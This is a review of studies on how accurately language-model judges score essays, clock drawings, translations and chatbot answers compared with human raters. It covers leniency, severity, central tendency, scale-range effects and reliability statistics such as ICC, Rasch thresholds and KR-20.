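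In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers grade model answers to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi language and culture. Four of five judges scored the answers 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points too high on average, while GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points too low. The rubrics deducted marks for specific errors that the human grader had found in each answer, so a judge that missed a listed error gave too high a score.

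In two studies with fewer human raters, the judge also scored work higher than the humans did. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge averaged 3.85 on work that participants had produced with GPT models, while three human raters averaged 3.52. For work produced with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. In *The Single-File Test* (2026), a Gemini judge scored AI-made web pages higher than the study's one human evaluator did. In all 11 experiments where the judge rated Gemini's pages higher overall, the human did too, which is some evidence against the judge favouring its own model family.

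A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can be very lenient even when its overall acceptance rate is close to correct. Jain and colleagues asked 14 models to check feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. About 92.5% of the comments were valid, so a judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid comments and rejected exactly 25% of the invalid ones would accept 94.4% of all comments. That is only about two percentage points above the true share, even though the judge would accept three quarters of the invalid comments.

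*Judging the Judges* (2024) models a judge as evaluating an answer properly with some probability and otherwise guessing, with a fixed chance of guessing "correct". A judge that recognizes 96% of correct answers and 25% of incorrect ones fits this model if it evaluates 21% of answers properly and accepts about 95% of the rest. On this account, the judge is lenient because it accepts answers it can't assess.

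Other judges of model outputs were not lenient. In *PsychAgent* (2026), Gemini 3 scored AI counsellors almost exactly as two human raters did, with average differences of −0.022 and −0.043. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored its own reports an average of 0.05 lower than the human evaluators did.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three low-cost judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on seven sets of work with ordered quality levels. All three gave lower average scores than the human raters on six of the seven sets. Their averages were 0.26 to 0.48 levels lower on an AI assistant's replies and 0.77 to 1.28 levels lower on essays by English learners, both on five-level scales. Some of the essay gap exists because the reference scores were human averages with half-levels rounded up. Compared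 with the unrounded averages, the judges' scores were still 0.54 to 1.04 levels lower.

### What separates lenient from severe results

The human ratings that judges are compared with explain more of these results than whether a student or a model wrote the text. Judges were not consistently harsh on students and lenient with models. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same definition of an engaging reply for two sets of dialogues. Judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the humans on the first set, but at most 0.31 below on the second. The human raters gave the top level in 59% of their ratings on the first set and 35% on the second, so they appear to have applied different standards despite using the same definition.

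Subject knowledge probably matters too. Payment specialists and native speakers of a dialect can recognise mistakes that a judge misses, and a missed mistake usually raises the score. Judges can also be more severe than less expert raters. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, crowd workers rated an answer about LED televisions as mostly or entirely accurate, while the judges rated it only partially accurate. One judge's output included the correction that such sets are LCD screens with LED backlighting.

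Expertise does not explain why the judges scored essays lower than humans did, since the human raters were often trained. The judges may notice the same errors but penalise them more. Some essays were by English learners in grades 8 to 12, and the raters' training may have taught them to judge errors against what such students usually write. The judges were given only a rubric whose top level meant "native-like facility". The judges' scores were much further below the humans' on grammar than on cohesion.

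Two other studies found a similar pattern. Jiao and colleagues estimated that the ten models were on average 0.52 logits harsher than the two humans on task completion and 0.82 logits harsher on language use. *Judging the Judges: A Rasch Analysis of Human and Large Language Model Raters* (2026), a conference paper on school writing, describes a model that matched a human expert's overall severity but was more lenient on ideas and harsher on language conventions. None of these studies changed only the standard, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

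Compression can also look like severity or leniency. Suppose a judge shrinks every score's distance from the midpoint of a five-point scale to 40%. It would average 2.6 on answers with an average reference score of 2 and appear lenient, but average 3.4 on answers with an average reference score of 4 and appear severe. Abdoli and colleagues discarded questions that a model answered perfectly, leaving answers with many errors, and most of their judges came out lenient. Humans mostly gave the top level on several of Rao and Callison-Burch's dialogue criteria, and the judges came out severe.

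Compression cannot explain all of the severity, however. On the English learners' essays, the Gemini judge scored the strongest essays 1.09 levels too low and the weakest 0.59 levels too low. A judge that only pulled scores toward the middle would have scored the weakest essays too high.

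## Whether judges avoid the ends of the scale, and why

Unlike the Gemini judge on the English learners' essays, some judges appear to score weak work too high and strong work too low. This central tendency is hard to confirm, because random error in the human scores produces the same pattern even when the judge is perfect.

### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

The most detailed case comes from the Clock Drawing Test, which helps to screen for cognitive impairment. A clinician asks a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and human raters score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, a University of Florida study from May 2026, compared language models' scores with human scores on drawings from a long-running survey of older Americans. To have enough cases at both ends of the scale, the researchers tested the models on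 100 drawings at each score from 1 to 5 and all 97 that had a 0, for a total of 597.

GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet each scored every drawing at a sampling temperature of zero. The prompt described each score in a few words and gave no examples. For comparison, the researchers trained several image-recognition networks on other drawings from the survey, using the human scores as targets.

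GPT-5 was the most accurate of the language models and came close to the best network on the usual measures. It was within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings, against 91% for the network, although its average error was larger, at 0.67 points against 0.52. It often erred at the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0, it scored 57 as 1 and only 34 as 0. Of the 100 that humans had scored 5, it scored 60 as 4 and only 22 as 5. Gemini scored just three of those 100 as 5.

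When the human score is 0 or 5, any error must be toward the centre, so counts of errors toward the centre need a comparison. GPT-5 erred toward the centre on 34.0% of all drawings and the best network on 25.6%, a difference too large to be chance. But GPT-5 also made more errors overall. The study's error averages imply that it missed the exact score on roughly 57% of drawings and the network on roughly 42%, so about six in ten errors were toward the centre for both. Their average scores also increased at similar rates as the human score went up. For each one-point increase in the human score, GPT-5's average score rose by 0.049 points less than the network's (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096), or about a quarter of a point over the whole scale.

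GPT-5's errors at the two ends of the scale seem to have different causes. At the bottom, it gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings that humans scored 0 and to only two of those they scored 1. Its zeros were almost all deserved, but it gave too few, as a rater who avoids the lowest score would. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that humans scored 5 and to 26 of those they scored 4. It gave fives about equally often to both groups, which suggests that it did not recognise what separated them for the human raters. The researchers instead take this as evidence that GPT-5 can award a 5 but habitually withholds it. However, a rater with that habit should withhold fives from the drawings humans scored 4 at least as often as from those they scored 5.

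The other three models were also severe at the top of the scale. The researchers treated a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. By that rule, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 19% of the drawings that humans had scored 4 or 5, while GPT-5.4 flagged 55%, Claude 69% and Gemini 72%. But those three missed only 1% to 4% of the drawings that humans had scored 3 or below, compared with 12% for GPT-5.

### Scored examples and plainer wording

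The researchers tested two explanations by changing the prompt. GPT-5 might have avoided extreme scores because the prompt had no examples of a 0 or a 5, so they added 30 scored drawings, five for each score. Medical language in the prompt might also have made its scoring cautious, so they wrote a version without that language.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error | Within one point | Zeros scored 0 | Fives scored 5 |
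|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical wording, no examples | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| Clinical wording, 30 examples | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| No clinical wording, no examples | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples more than doubled the share of fives that GPT-5 scored correctly, so a large part of its error at the top of the scale came from lacking the human raters' standard for a 5. The examples helped much less with the zeros. Gemini and Claude still scored toward the centre when given examples.

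Removing the clinical wording made the scores worse, the opposite of what the caution hypothesis predicts. But the new prompt also changed the task. GPT-5 now had to rate how accurately the drawing showed a clock at 11:10, a time the clinical prompt had not mentioned. It may have given fewer fives because this standard was stricter.

The researchers conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to current models and not a product of the prompt. Their results show only that neither of these two changes removed it. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on 386 drawings from Thai patients, so the effect isn't confined to one survey. But both collections use the same scoring scale, and neither shows how judges score essays or model answers.

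### How random error in human scores imitates central tendency

Regression to the mean can make even a perfect judge appear to compress scores, and the size of the effect depends on the reliability of the human scores, which is the share of their variance that comes from true quality. If each human score is the true quality plus a random error, and a perfect judge reports the true quality exactly, the slope of the judge's scores against the human scores is:

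slope = covariance of judge and human scores / variance of human scores = variance of quality / variance of human scores = reliability

If the human scores have a reliability of 0.7, a perfect judge appears to shrink them by a factor of 0.7. Essays that humans scored 10 points above average get judge scores that average only 7 points above it. Sorting the essays by the judge's scores removes the effect, because essays the judge scores 7 points above average also have human scores that average 7 points above.

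A reliability of 0.7 is realistic for a single human rater. When two raters are equally good and make independent errors, the correlation between their scores equals each rater's reliability. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the scores of the two trained ASAP raters correlated at 0.62 to 0.77 across the four essay sets.

The same audit shows how misleading the raw pattern can be. On the Brazilian ENEM essays, the twelve judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth, a swing of 278 points. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, which puts the averages of those two fifths roughly 500 points apart. If the human scores had a reliability of 0.7, even perfect judges would show a swing of about 150 points, more than half of the observed one. Nobody knows the reliability because each essay has only one set of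 marks, so Sunkavalli treats the ENEM figures as upper bounds.

### The check with two independent raters

The ASAP essays allow a fairer test, because Sunkavalli could sort them into bands by one human rater's scores and measure the judges' errors against a second rater's scores. A perfect judge would match the second rater's scores on average in every band. The table shows how the eleven judges' errors changed from weaker to stronger essays. A negative slope means compression. The severity column averages the judges' individual results, and both columns are percentages of the score range.

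| ASAP set | Average error of the judges | Median slope of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −31% | −27% |
| 1 | −24% | −14% |
| 2 | −14% | No compression |
| 8 | −8% | +8% |

On sets 1 and 7, all eleven judges had negative slopes. As a control, Sunkavalli ran the same calculation on the first human rater's scores and got a positive slope on both sets. Chance errors in the sorting produce a positive slope for the rater who did the sorting, so they cannot explain the judges' negative slopes. On set 8, which contains long narratives, the judges exaggerated the differences between essays.

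The compression was therefore real on two sets, but it may not have been central tendency. The sets are in the same order in both columns, with the most compression where the judges were most severe. Severity could cause this pattern, because a severe judge has less room to lower weak essays than strong ones. Its errors then become more negative as quality rises, even if it uses the lowest scores freely. Compression could also make a judge look severe, since withholding high scores lowers its average. Four sets are too few to decide between these explanations.

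### Narrower spread on three more collections

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, looked for score compression by comparing the standard deviations of model and human scores. They had five open-weight models score nearly 40,000 essays from three public collections. One prompt gave only the names of the criteria and the scale, and the other added the full rubric. They reported standard deviations for their best model, Llama 3.1 70B, on ten criteria under both prompts, and all 20 were smaller than those of the human scores.

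Human error again explains some of that gap, because it widens the spread of the human scores. If those scores had a reliability of 0.7, a perfect judge's standard deviation would be 84% of the humans' (the square root of 0.7). Fourteen of the 20 comparisons fall below that level. The lowest ratio was for grammar in essays by English learners, scored with the full rubric, where the model's standard deviation was 0.37 and the humans' was 0.69. A perfect judge would produce that ratio only if the human scores had a reliability of 0.29. The model also scored grammar almost a full point too low on a five-point scale, so the bottom of the scale may have added to the compression.

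The spread of the model's scores changed considerably with the prompt, so the compression is hard to regard as a fixed trait of the model. When the model gave each essay one overall score, adding the full rubric widened the spread from 0.72 to 0.91, compared with 1.01 for the humans. But when it scored the English learners' essays on six criteria, adding the rubric narrowed the spread on all six.

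Kucia and colleagues found that the model sometimes agreed poorly with humans even when it was neither severe nor lenient on average. Compression, which they suggest as a possible explanation, can account for only a little of this. When the model used the full rubric to score the content of essays by learners of English as a foreign language, its average was only 0.02 points from the humans', and its standard deviation was 0.71, compared with 0.99 for the humans. By the formula for weighted kappa, a judge with these values whose scores correlated perfectly with the humans' would still have a kappa of about 0.95. The observed kappa was 0.41, so most of the disagreement came from placing essays in a different order.

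### Whether the clock drawings have the same problem

The clock-drawing study compares the models with a single human score for each drawing, so it is open to the same objection. Choosing equal numbers of drawings at each score doesn't help, because drawings that humans scored wrongly enter the sample with their wrong scores.

The zeros are especially vulnerable to human rating errors because they are so rare, with only 97 in a test set of roughly 12,700 drawings. Suppose 1,000 of those drawings deserved a 1, and the human raters gave 3% of them a 0 by mistake. Then 30 of the 97 zeros would really be ones, and a perfect judge would appear to overrate them.

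The trained networks provide a partial control because they were tested on the same drawings, against the same human scores, and could not predict the random errors in those scores either. Random error therefore cannot easily explain why GPT-5's slope was lower than the best network's, but that difference was only 0.049. Random error could explain much of the shrinkage the two share.

The networks also had the advantage of learning from tens of thousands of drawings how the survey's raters distinguished a 0 from a 1. GPT-5 had only the phrases "not recognizable as a clock" and "severely distorted". If it distinguished the two scores differently, it would appear to avoid 0s. A second, independent human score for each drawing would show how much of the effect remains once random error is removed.

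### Reporting only the most probable score

One possible cause of compression is how software reads a score from a model. Before it writes a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible number, and at a temperature of zero it outputs the most probable one. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that different sets of probabilities can therefore produce the same score. For example, a judge might give one answer a 20% chance of a 3, a 50% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 5, and give another answer chances of 40%, 50% and 10%. Both receive a 4, although their probability-weighted averages are 4.1 and 3.7.

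In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), averaging a judge's possible scores by their probabilities was more accurate than taking the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons. This supports the claim that taking the most probable score loses distinctions between answers, but it does not show that judges avoid the ends of the scale. Taking the most probable score makes extreme scores easier to reach. An answer with a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4 gets a 5 by that method and a 4.6 by averaging.

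Averaging over the score probabilities also cannot explain compression when a judge puts almost all the probability on one score. *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM* (2024) describes a model that put nearly 100% of the probability on one score when rating news summaries. The average and the most probable score are then almost identical, so any compression must have arisen earlier, when the model formed its judgement.

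### Alignment training

After its initial training on text, a model usually goes through alignment, in which developers train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether alignment makes a judge overuse certain scores. They compared four small open models, from the Gemma, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, before and after alignment. Among other tasks, the models rated translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9.

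Before alignment, the score distributions varied. Afterwards, the scores clustered around 8, and their distributions looked similar across language pairs, even where the human scores differed. One measure of this clustering is kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and high when most scores sit in a sharp peak and a few lie far away. On English-to-German translations, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.27 to 128, compared with 1.48 for the human scores.

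The effect varied by task and model. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar corrections but in only 15 of 28 on translations, and Gemma and Mistral accounted for 12 of those 15. Alignment also improved the models' correlation with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons. The four exceptions all involved Gemma, whose scores generally piled up the most. Scores may have varied more before alignment partly because models that did not understand the task answered more or less at random.

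This is the most direct test of a cause in language models, and it supports alignment as a source of restricted range. It is weaker evidence that alignment causes central tendency, because 8 is close to the top of a scale from 0 to 9. Kurtosis also cannot detect central tendency, since shrinking every score toward the midpoint by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study cannot identify which part of the training was responsible, because the developers have not fully disclosed their alignment data and methods.

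The clock-drawing researchers suggest a more specific mechanism, in which models learn from the people whose preferences guide alignment to avoid extreme ratings. This is a conjecture, because they did not test any model before alignment. Preference training also commonly has people choose the better of two answers, which involves no rating scale. In that case, models would have to learn the aversion indirectly, for instance from cautious language in the preferred answers.

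### Caution under uncertainty

Moderate scores can also be a sensible response to weak evidence. Igor Douven made this argument about people in a 2018 paper on rating scales. He argued that an extreme rating requires strong evidence, so someone unsure may reasonably choose a middle category, according to the summary in *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings*.

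The argument has a simple mathematical form. A rater starts with an expectation of how good the work usually is, then forms an impression of the particular piece. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* gives the weighting that minimises the overall error:

estimate = w × expectation + (1 − w) × impression

w = (1 / variance of quality) / (1 / variance of quality + 1 / variance of the impression's error)

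Suppose essay quality averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater's impressions contain random errors with the same standard deviation. Then w is 0.5, and an essay that looks like a 5 should get a 4. Pulling scores toward the average in this way reduces the average squared error from 1 to 0.5, compared with reporting impressions directly. If the impressions were more accurate, w would be smaller and the scores would spread out more.

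The formula therefore predicts that raters pull their scores further toward the middle when they are less sure. *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment* (Xiang, Graeber and colleagues, 2021) studied this connection in people. The closest test on language models is *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025), which asked nine models to estimate quantities such as the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths and the duration of a conversation. In one of the line-length experiments, Llama 4 Maverick's estimates shifted toward the centre of the range, much as human estimates do.

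They then changed the conditions in ways that should make a rational observer rely more on its expectation, such as blurring the images or providing more earlier trials. More accurate models generally shifted in the predicted direction more consistently. This shows that language models can behave as the formula predicts, but the tasks had exact answers and involved no judgement of quality. The prompts also included earlier trials, from which a model could learn what to expect. A pointwise judge sees one answer at a time, so its expectation must come from training.

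The score a judge expects need not be in the middle of the scale. A judge that expects most translations to deserve an 8 would move its scores toward 8 when unsure. Caution could then explain both the inward errors on clock drawings and the pile-up that Sato and colleagues found, but this is still a conjecture, and one of their results is some evidence against it. Three of their four models gave the most common score more often when the source sentence and its translation were easy for a language model to predict, whereas a cautious judge should give its usual score more often when the text is confusing. However, the correlations were weak, between −0.19 and −0.31, and fluent translations may simply have deserved an 8.

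A more direct test would have a judge score the same essays twice, once in full and once with half of the text removed. If caution causes the compression, the judge's scores for the shortened essays should be closer to its usual score.

### The incentive to agree

Human raters may also avoid extreme scores for a reason unrelated to the quality of what they are rating. Linacre (1998), in *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, describes a common arrangement in which two people rate every performance, and a third rates it if their scores differ by more than one point. Disagreements create extra work, and raters who disagree too often may lose their place on the panel. Linacre argues that raters therefore avoid the extreme categories whenever they are in doubt.

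Suppose a rater using a scale from 1 to 5 believes that a colleague is equally likely to give a 3, a 4 or a 5. Giving a 4 can never trigger a third rating, while giving a 5 does so if the colleague gives a 3, which happens one time in three. A rater who wants to avoid a third rating therefore gives a 4 even to work that deserves a 5. The two raters then agree closely, but partly because they no longer report their actual judgments.

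A language model scoring a single answer faces no such penalty. It could still learn to avoid the ends of the scale if developers trained it to match human scores and penalised large misses more heavily than small ones, because moderate scores would then be safer when the model is uncertain. None of the language model studies described here tested this.

The incentive matters even if it has no effect on models, because researchers measure compression against human scores. If human raters avoid the ends of the scale, a judge that uses the full range correctly will appear to exaggerate differences, as the judges did on ASAP set 8, and a judge that compresses scores as much as the humans do will appear to have no central tendency.

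## Which score values judges use, and how the sample misleads

A judge that avoids the ends of a scale works with a shorter scale than the one in its prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical judges on a five-point scale. One gives every score from 1 to 5 and the other gives only 3, 4 and 5, so a 3 is the middle score from the first judge but the lowest from the second. Counting the scores shows which values a judge uses but not why the others are missing. The judge may avoid them even when answers deserve them, it may have misread the rubric, or the sample may contain no answers that deserve them.

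### Unused scores and favourite numbers

*CoMPASS* (2026) is a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment. Two judges scored the same replies, with higher scores for more encouragement. The second judge rarely gave a 0 and scored replies that kept a proper distance as merely neutral, probably because it misread the rubric. The researchers think it applied a clause meant for one group of signals to all seven. The two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the highest-scoring chatbot's average was 7.1 times the lowest's with the first judge and only 2.4 times with the second. Of 24 planned comparisons between test and control conversations, 22 were statistically significant with the first judge and 12 with the second.

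Judges can also leave much of a long scale unused. One judge that could give any whole number from 0 to 100 gave only about 20 different scores, roughly the number of multiples of five in that range. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) treats a preference for specific numbers, regardless of the text, as a separate bias. It estimates this bias by asking the model for random numbers within the score range, since a model with no preference would produce each number about equally often. The preferred numbers vary by model, task and range. The method is indirect, because the numbers a model produces when asked for random ones may differ from those it prefers when judging.

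*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) keeps the description of each rubric level but reverses the numbers, then converts the scores back. Judges change some scores even when they see the same prompt twice, so the study compares the disagreement after the reversal with the disagreement between repeated runs. Disagreement was higher after the reversal, so the numerals themselves affect the score. Using a larger model did not remove the effect.

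Changing the scoring range also shifts scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), after conversion to a common scale, GPT-OSS 20B's scores differed from its own five-point ratings by more than 10 points in 51.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the larger GPT-OSS 120B. Larger models were not always more consistent, though. In the Qwen3 family, the 8B model was the most consistent across ranges, although the 14B model was better at telling good answers from bad.

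### Scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a scale's range affects how well model judges agree with humans. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items included 25 from each of six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and open-ended chat answers. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so all three allowed equally fine distinctions.

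The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

The ICC, unlike a correlation, falls when one rater is harsher than another, because differences in severity add to the rater variance. To compare humans with models, Li and colleagues treated the average human score and the average model score as the scores of two raters.

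| Scale | ICC of the human panel | ICC of the model panel | ICC between humans and models | Average difference, share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale came out best, but Li and colleagues did not test why. The human raters may be part of the reason. From the 0–5 scale to the 0–10 scale, the six men's agreement with one another fell from 0.904 to 0.836, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The six women's agreement with the models fell less, from 0.831 to 0.805. A few raters who used the 0–10 scale differently from the others could produce this pattern.

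The 0–5 scale's lead of 0.013 over the 0–100 scale is too small to rely on. Gemini's agreement with humans on the 0–100 scale varied from 0.704 to 0.784 when only the sampling temperature changed. The best scale also depended on the task, with 0–100 doing best on sentence similarity and 0–10 on chat answers.

The same model often gave different scores on different scales, even after the scores were converted to a common range. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) between a model's three sets of scores was 0.949 on toxicity but 0.740 on chat answers, where Mistral 7B's was only 0.479. Some of this disagreement may be random, since the models ran at a temperature of 1.

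### Thresholds out of order

The thresholds in a Rasch model are the points where two neighbouring scores are equally likely, and they provide a finer check on how raters use a scale. When a scale works as intended, each threshold is higher than the last, and each score in turn becomes the most likely as quality increases. If a threshold is lower than the one before it, the thresholds are disordered, and the score between them is not the most likely at any level of quality.

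The table shows the probability of each score on a scale from 0 to 2 when the values for answer quality, rater and criterion are all 0.

| Thresholds | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 (ordered) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 1 and −1 (disordered) | 42% | 16% | 42% |

With either pair of thresholds, a score of 1 is most likely at quality 0. With the disordered pair, its probability there is only 16%, so as quality rises, raters mostly switch from 0 to 2 without using 1.

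Disorder therefore means that raters seldom use a score where it should apply. They may find the category too narrow to be useful or be unable to tell it from its neighbours. Averaging the latent quality of the work that received each score can show which is the case. If the averages rise with the score, raters understand the order of the categories but rarely need the middle one; otherwise, they are confusing the categories.

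Sachdeva and Boudol examined the thresholds of the nine models in their hate speech study, using answers about 5,990 comments. Nine of the ten questions offered five answers and so had four thresholds each. The thresholds were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack, and had one step out of order for insult and for status. They had no consistent order for the questions about dehumanising people, calling for violence and calling for genocide.

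The models nevertheless agreed with one another. On the violence question, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). But raters can agree perfectly while using only two answers on a five-point scale, if they all switch from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at the same point.

The disordered thresholds may come from the questions as much as from the models. The corpus's creators had also found them in human answers to the genocide question, and reduced it to two categories. The scale that Sachdeva and Boudol calibrated on human answers also has only two categories each for dehumanisation and violence. A comment either calls for genocide or does not, which leaves little for the intermediate answers to describe. The usual repair is to merge neighbouring answers, which loses little information where raters hardly distinguish them.

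### The graded response model

Unequal use of the scale also makes judges hard to compare, because no model can estimate a threshold for a score that never occurs. In the example of two judges on a five-point scale, the first has four thresholds and the second only two. Choi and colleagues therefore compare judges by the latent quality that their scores imply for each piece of work. They estimate it with the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969. With a and b in place of Choi and colleagues' Greek letters, the model reads:

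P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

- θ is the latent quality of the answer.
- bₖ is the threshold for score k, the quality at which the judge gives k or more half of the time.
- a is the discrimination, or how steeply the judge's scores rise with quality.

An answer one unit above a threshold has an 88% chance of clearing it if the rater's discrimination, a, is 2, but only a 62% chance if a is 0.5. The many-facet Rasch model gives all raters the same discrimination. The graded response model forces the thresholds into order, so it cannot be used to detect disordered thresholds.

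One score per answer would not be enough to estimate all these values, so Choi and colleagues gave each judge four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but all four share the same θ for each answer. Seven judges from the Gemini, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Llama 4 families scored news summaries, dialogue replies, chatbot answers and generated images at a temperature of zero.

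The main measure of a judge's consistency is marginal reliability:

reliability = variance of the quality estimates / (variance of the quality estimates + average error variance)

The error variance is the uncertainty in each of the model's estimates. Choi and colleagues accept values above 0.7 and take lower ones as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". The table gives the range across the seven judges for some of the 20 criteria, and a breadth ratio that compares judges with humans.

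| Material and criterion | Reliability | Breadth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, coherence | 0.84–0.94 | 0.98–1.66 |
| Summaries, consistency | 0.55–0.91 | 1.29–2.20 |
| Dialogue replies, naturalness | 0.57–0.87 | 1.71–3.19 |
| Dialogue replies, understandability | 0.34–0.53 | 2.29–2.89 |
| Chatbot answers, helpfulness | 0.64–0.86 | 1.58–1.86 |
| Chatbot answers, coherence | 0.40–0.68 | 1.03–1.48 |
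| Edited images, visual quality | 0.80–0.93 | 3.47–4.40 |

Scores can be reliable and still be wrong. The judges of images were among the most reliable, yet their scores barely correlated with human scores. The four prompts are nearly identical, so a judge is likely to make the same mistake in all four, and the rater-effect model then counts the mistake as quality.

The scale affected reliability as well. Three of the dialogue criteria originally had three-point scales, on which reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87. On five-point scales, it was at least 0.90 for every judge and criterion, and seven-point scales did not consistently raise it further.

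### What the breadth ratio measures

Choi and colleagues calculate the breadth ratio by subtracting the median θ of the work that received a judge's lowest score from the median θ of the work that received its highest. They then divide this difference by the same difference for human raters. The ratio was above 1 in 136 of the 140 combinations of judge and criterion.

The ratio depends largely on how exceptional work must be to receive the highest or lowest score, because the model assumes that quality has a standard deviation of 1 in every fit. Choi and colleagues call a judge with a ratio above 1 insensitive, which fits better than their other interpretation, that the judge perceives a wider range of quality than humans do. That interpretation makes a ratio above 1 seem to contradict the evidence of score compression.

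A judge can have a high ratio because it avoids the ends of the scale. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and the human raters give the top score to the best 20% of answers and the bottom score to the worst 20%. The medians of those two groups are 1.28 standard deviations above and below the average, so they are 2.56 apart. If a judge gives the top score to only the best 2% and the bottom score to only the worst 2%, its medians are 4.65 apart, and its ratio is 4.65/2.56, or about 1.8.

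The ratio cannot detect restricted range, because it uses the highest and lowest scores that occur. A judge that gives the worst 20% of answers a 3 and the best 20% a 5 has a distance of 2.56 and a ratio of 1, although it never gives a score of 1 or 2. Leniency is also hard to detect in this framework, because every fit centres quality near 0. Uniform leniency therefore shifts the judge's thresholds and leaves its distribution of θ largely unchanged, so comparing that distribution with the humans', as Choi and colleagues propose, is unlikely to reveal it.

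### How the spread of the sample changes reliability

All seven judges had low reliability on the understandability of dialogue replies, which suggests that the replies were at least partly the cause. If nearly every reply is understandable, even a good judge has few differences to find. Zhu (2026) makes this objection to the 0.7 rule in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. A judge with an error variance of 0.25 has a reliability of 0.80 when the quality of the answers has a variance of 1, but 0.50 when that variance is 0.25, so it fails the rule on the more uniform sample.

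Zhu demonstrated the problem with an older statistic, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient or KR-20. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 short answers to science questions against lists of ten points, deciding for each point whether the answer contained it. Zhu had assembled the answers from prepared sentences and so knew every correct verdict. KR-20 measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers:

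KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

K is the number of points, and p is the share of answers that contain a given point according to the verdicts. The formula has no term for the judge. The coefficient rises when answers that have one point tend to have the others too, because the totals then vary more.

On the 180 answers with usable output, the coefficient was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, although the judge was wrong on 4.72% of points. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. The close match was partly luck, because the judge's errors clustered in the same answers, which raised the coefficient. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered it to about 0.470.

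Zhu then simulated samples with different spreads of quality, keeping the judge's error rate at 4.72%. At a spread of 0, every answer has a 50% chance of containing each point. At a spread of 0.8, the chance varies from 10% for the weakest answers to 90% for the strongest.

| Spread of the sample | KR-20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 |

A short calculation reproduces these figures closely. If s is the spread and e is the error rate, the average correlation r between two points on the checklist, and the coefficient for ten points, are:

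r = s²(1 − 2e)² / 3

KR-20 ≈ 10r / (1 + 9r)

The coefficient depends on the spread s and the error rate e only through the product s(1 − 2e), so it cannot separate them. A judge with a spread of 0.6 and 10% errors has the same product, 0.48, as a judge with a spread of 0.8 and 20% errors. In Zhu's simulations, the two judges had coefficients of 0.451 and 0.457.

How much the sampled answers vary in quality may also explain an odd result in the grading-scale study. On the 0–5 scale, human and model scores differed least on chat answers, by 8.5% of the range on average, but their ICC was lowest there, at 0.517. If the chat answers were similar in quality, even small scoring errors would be large compared with the differences between answers, which would lower the ICC.

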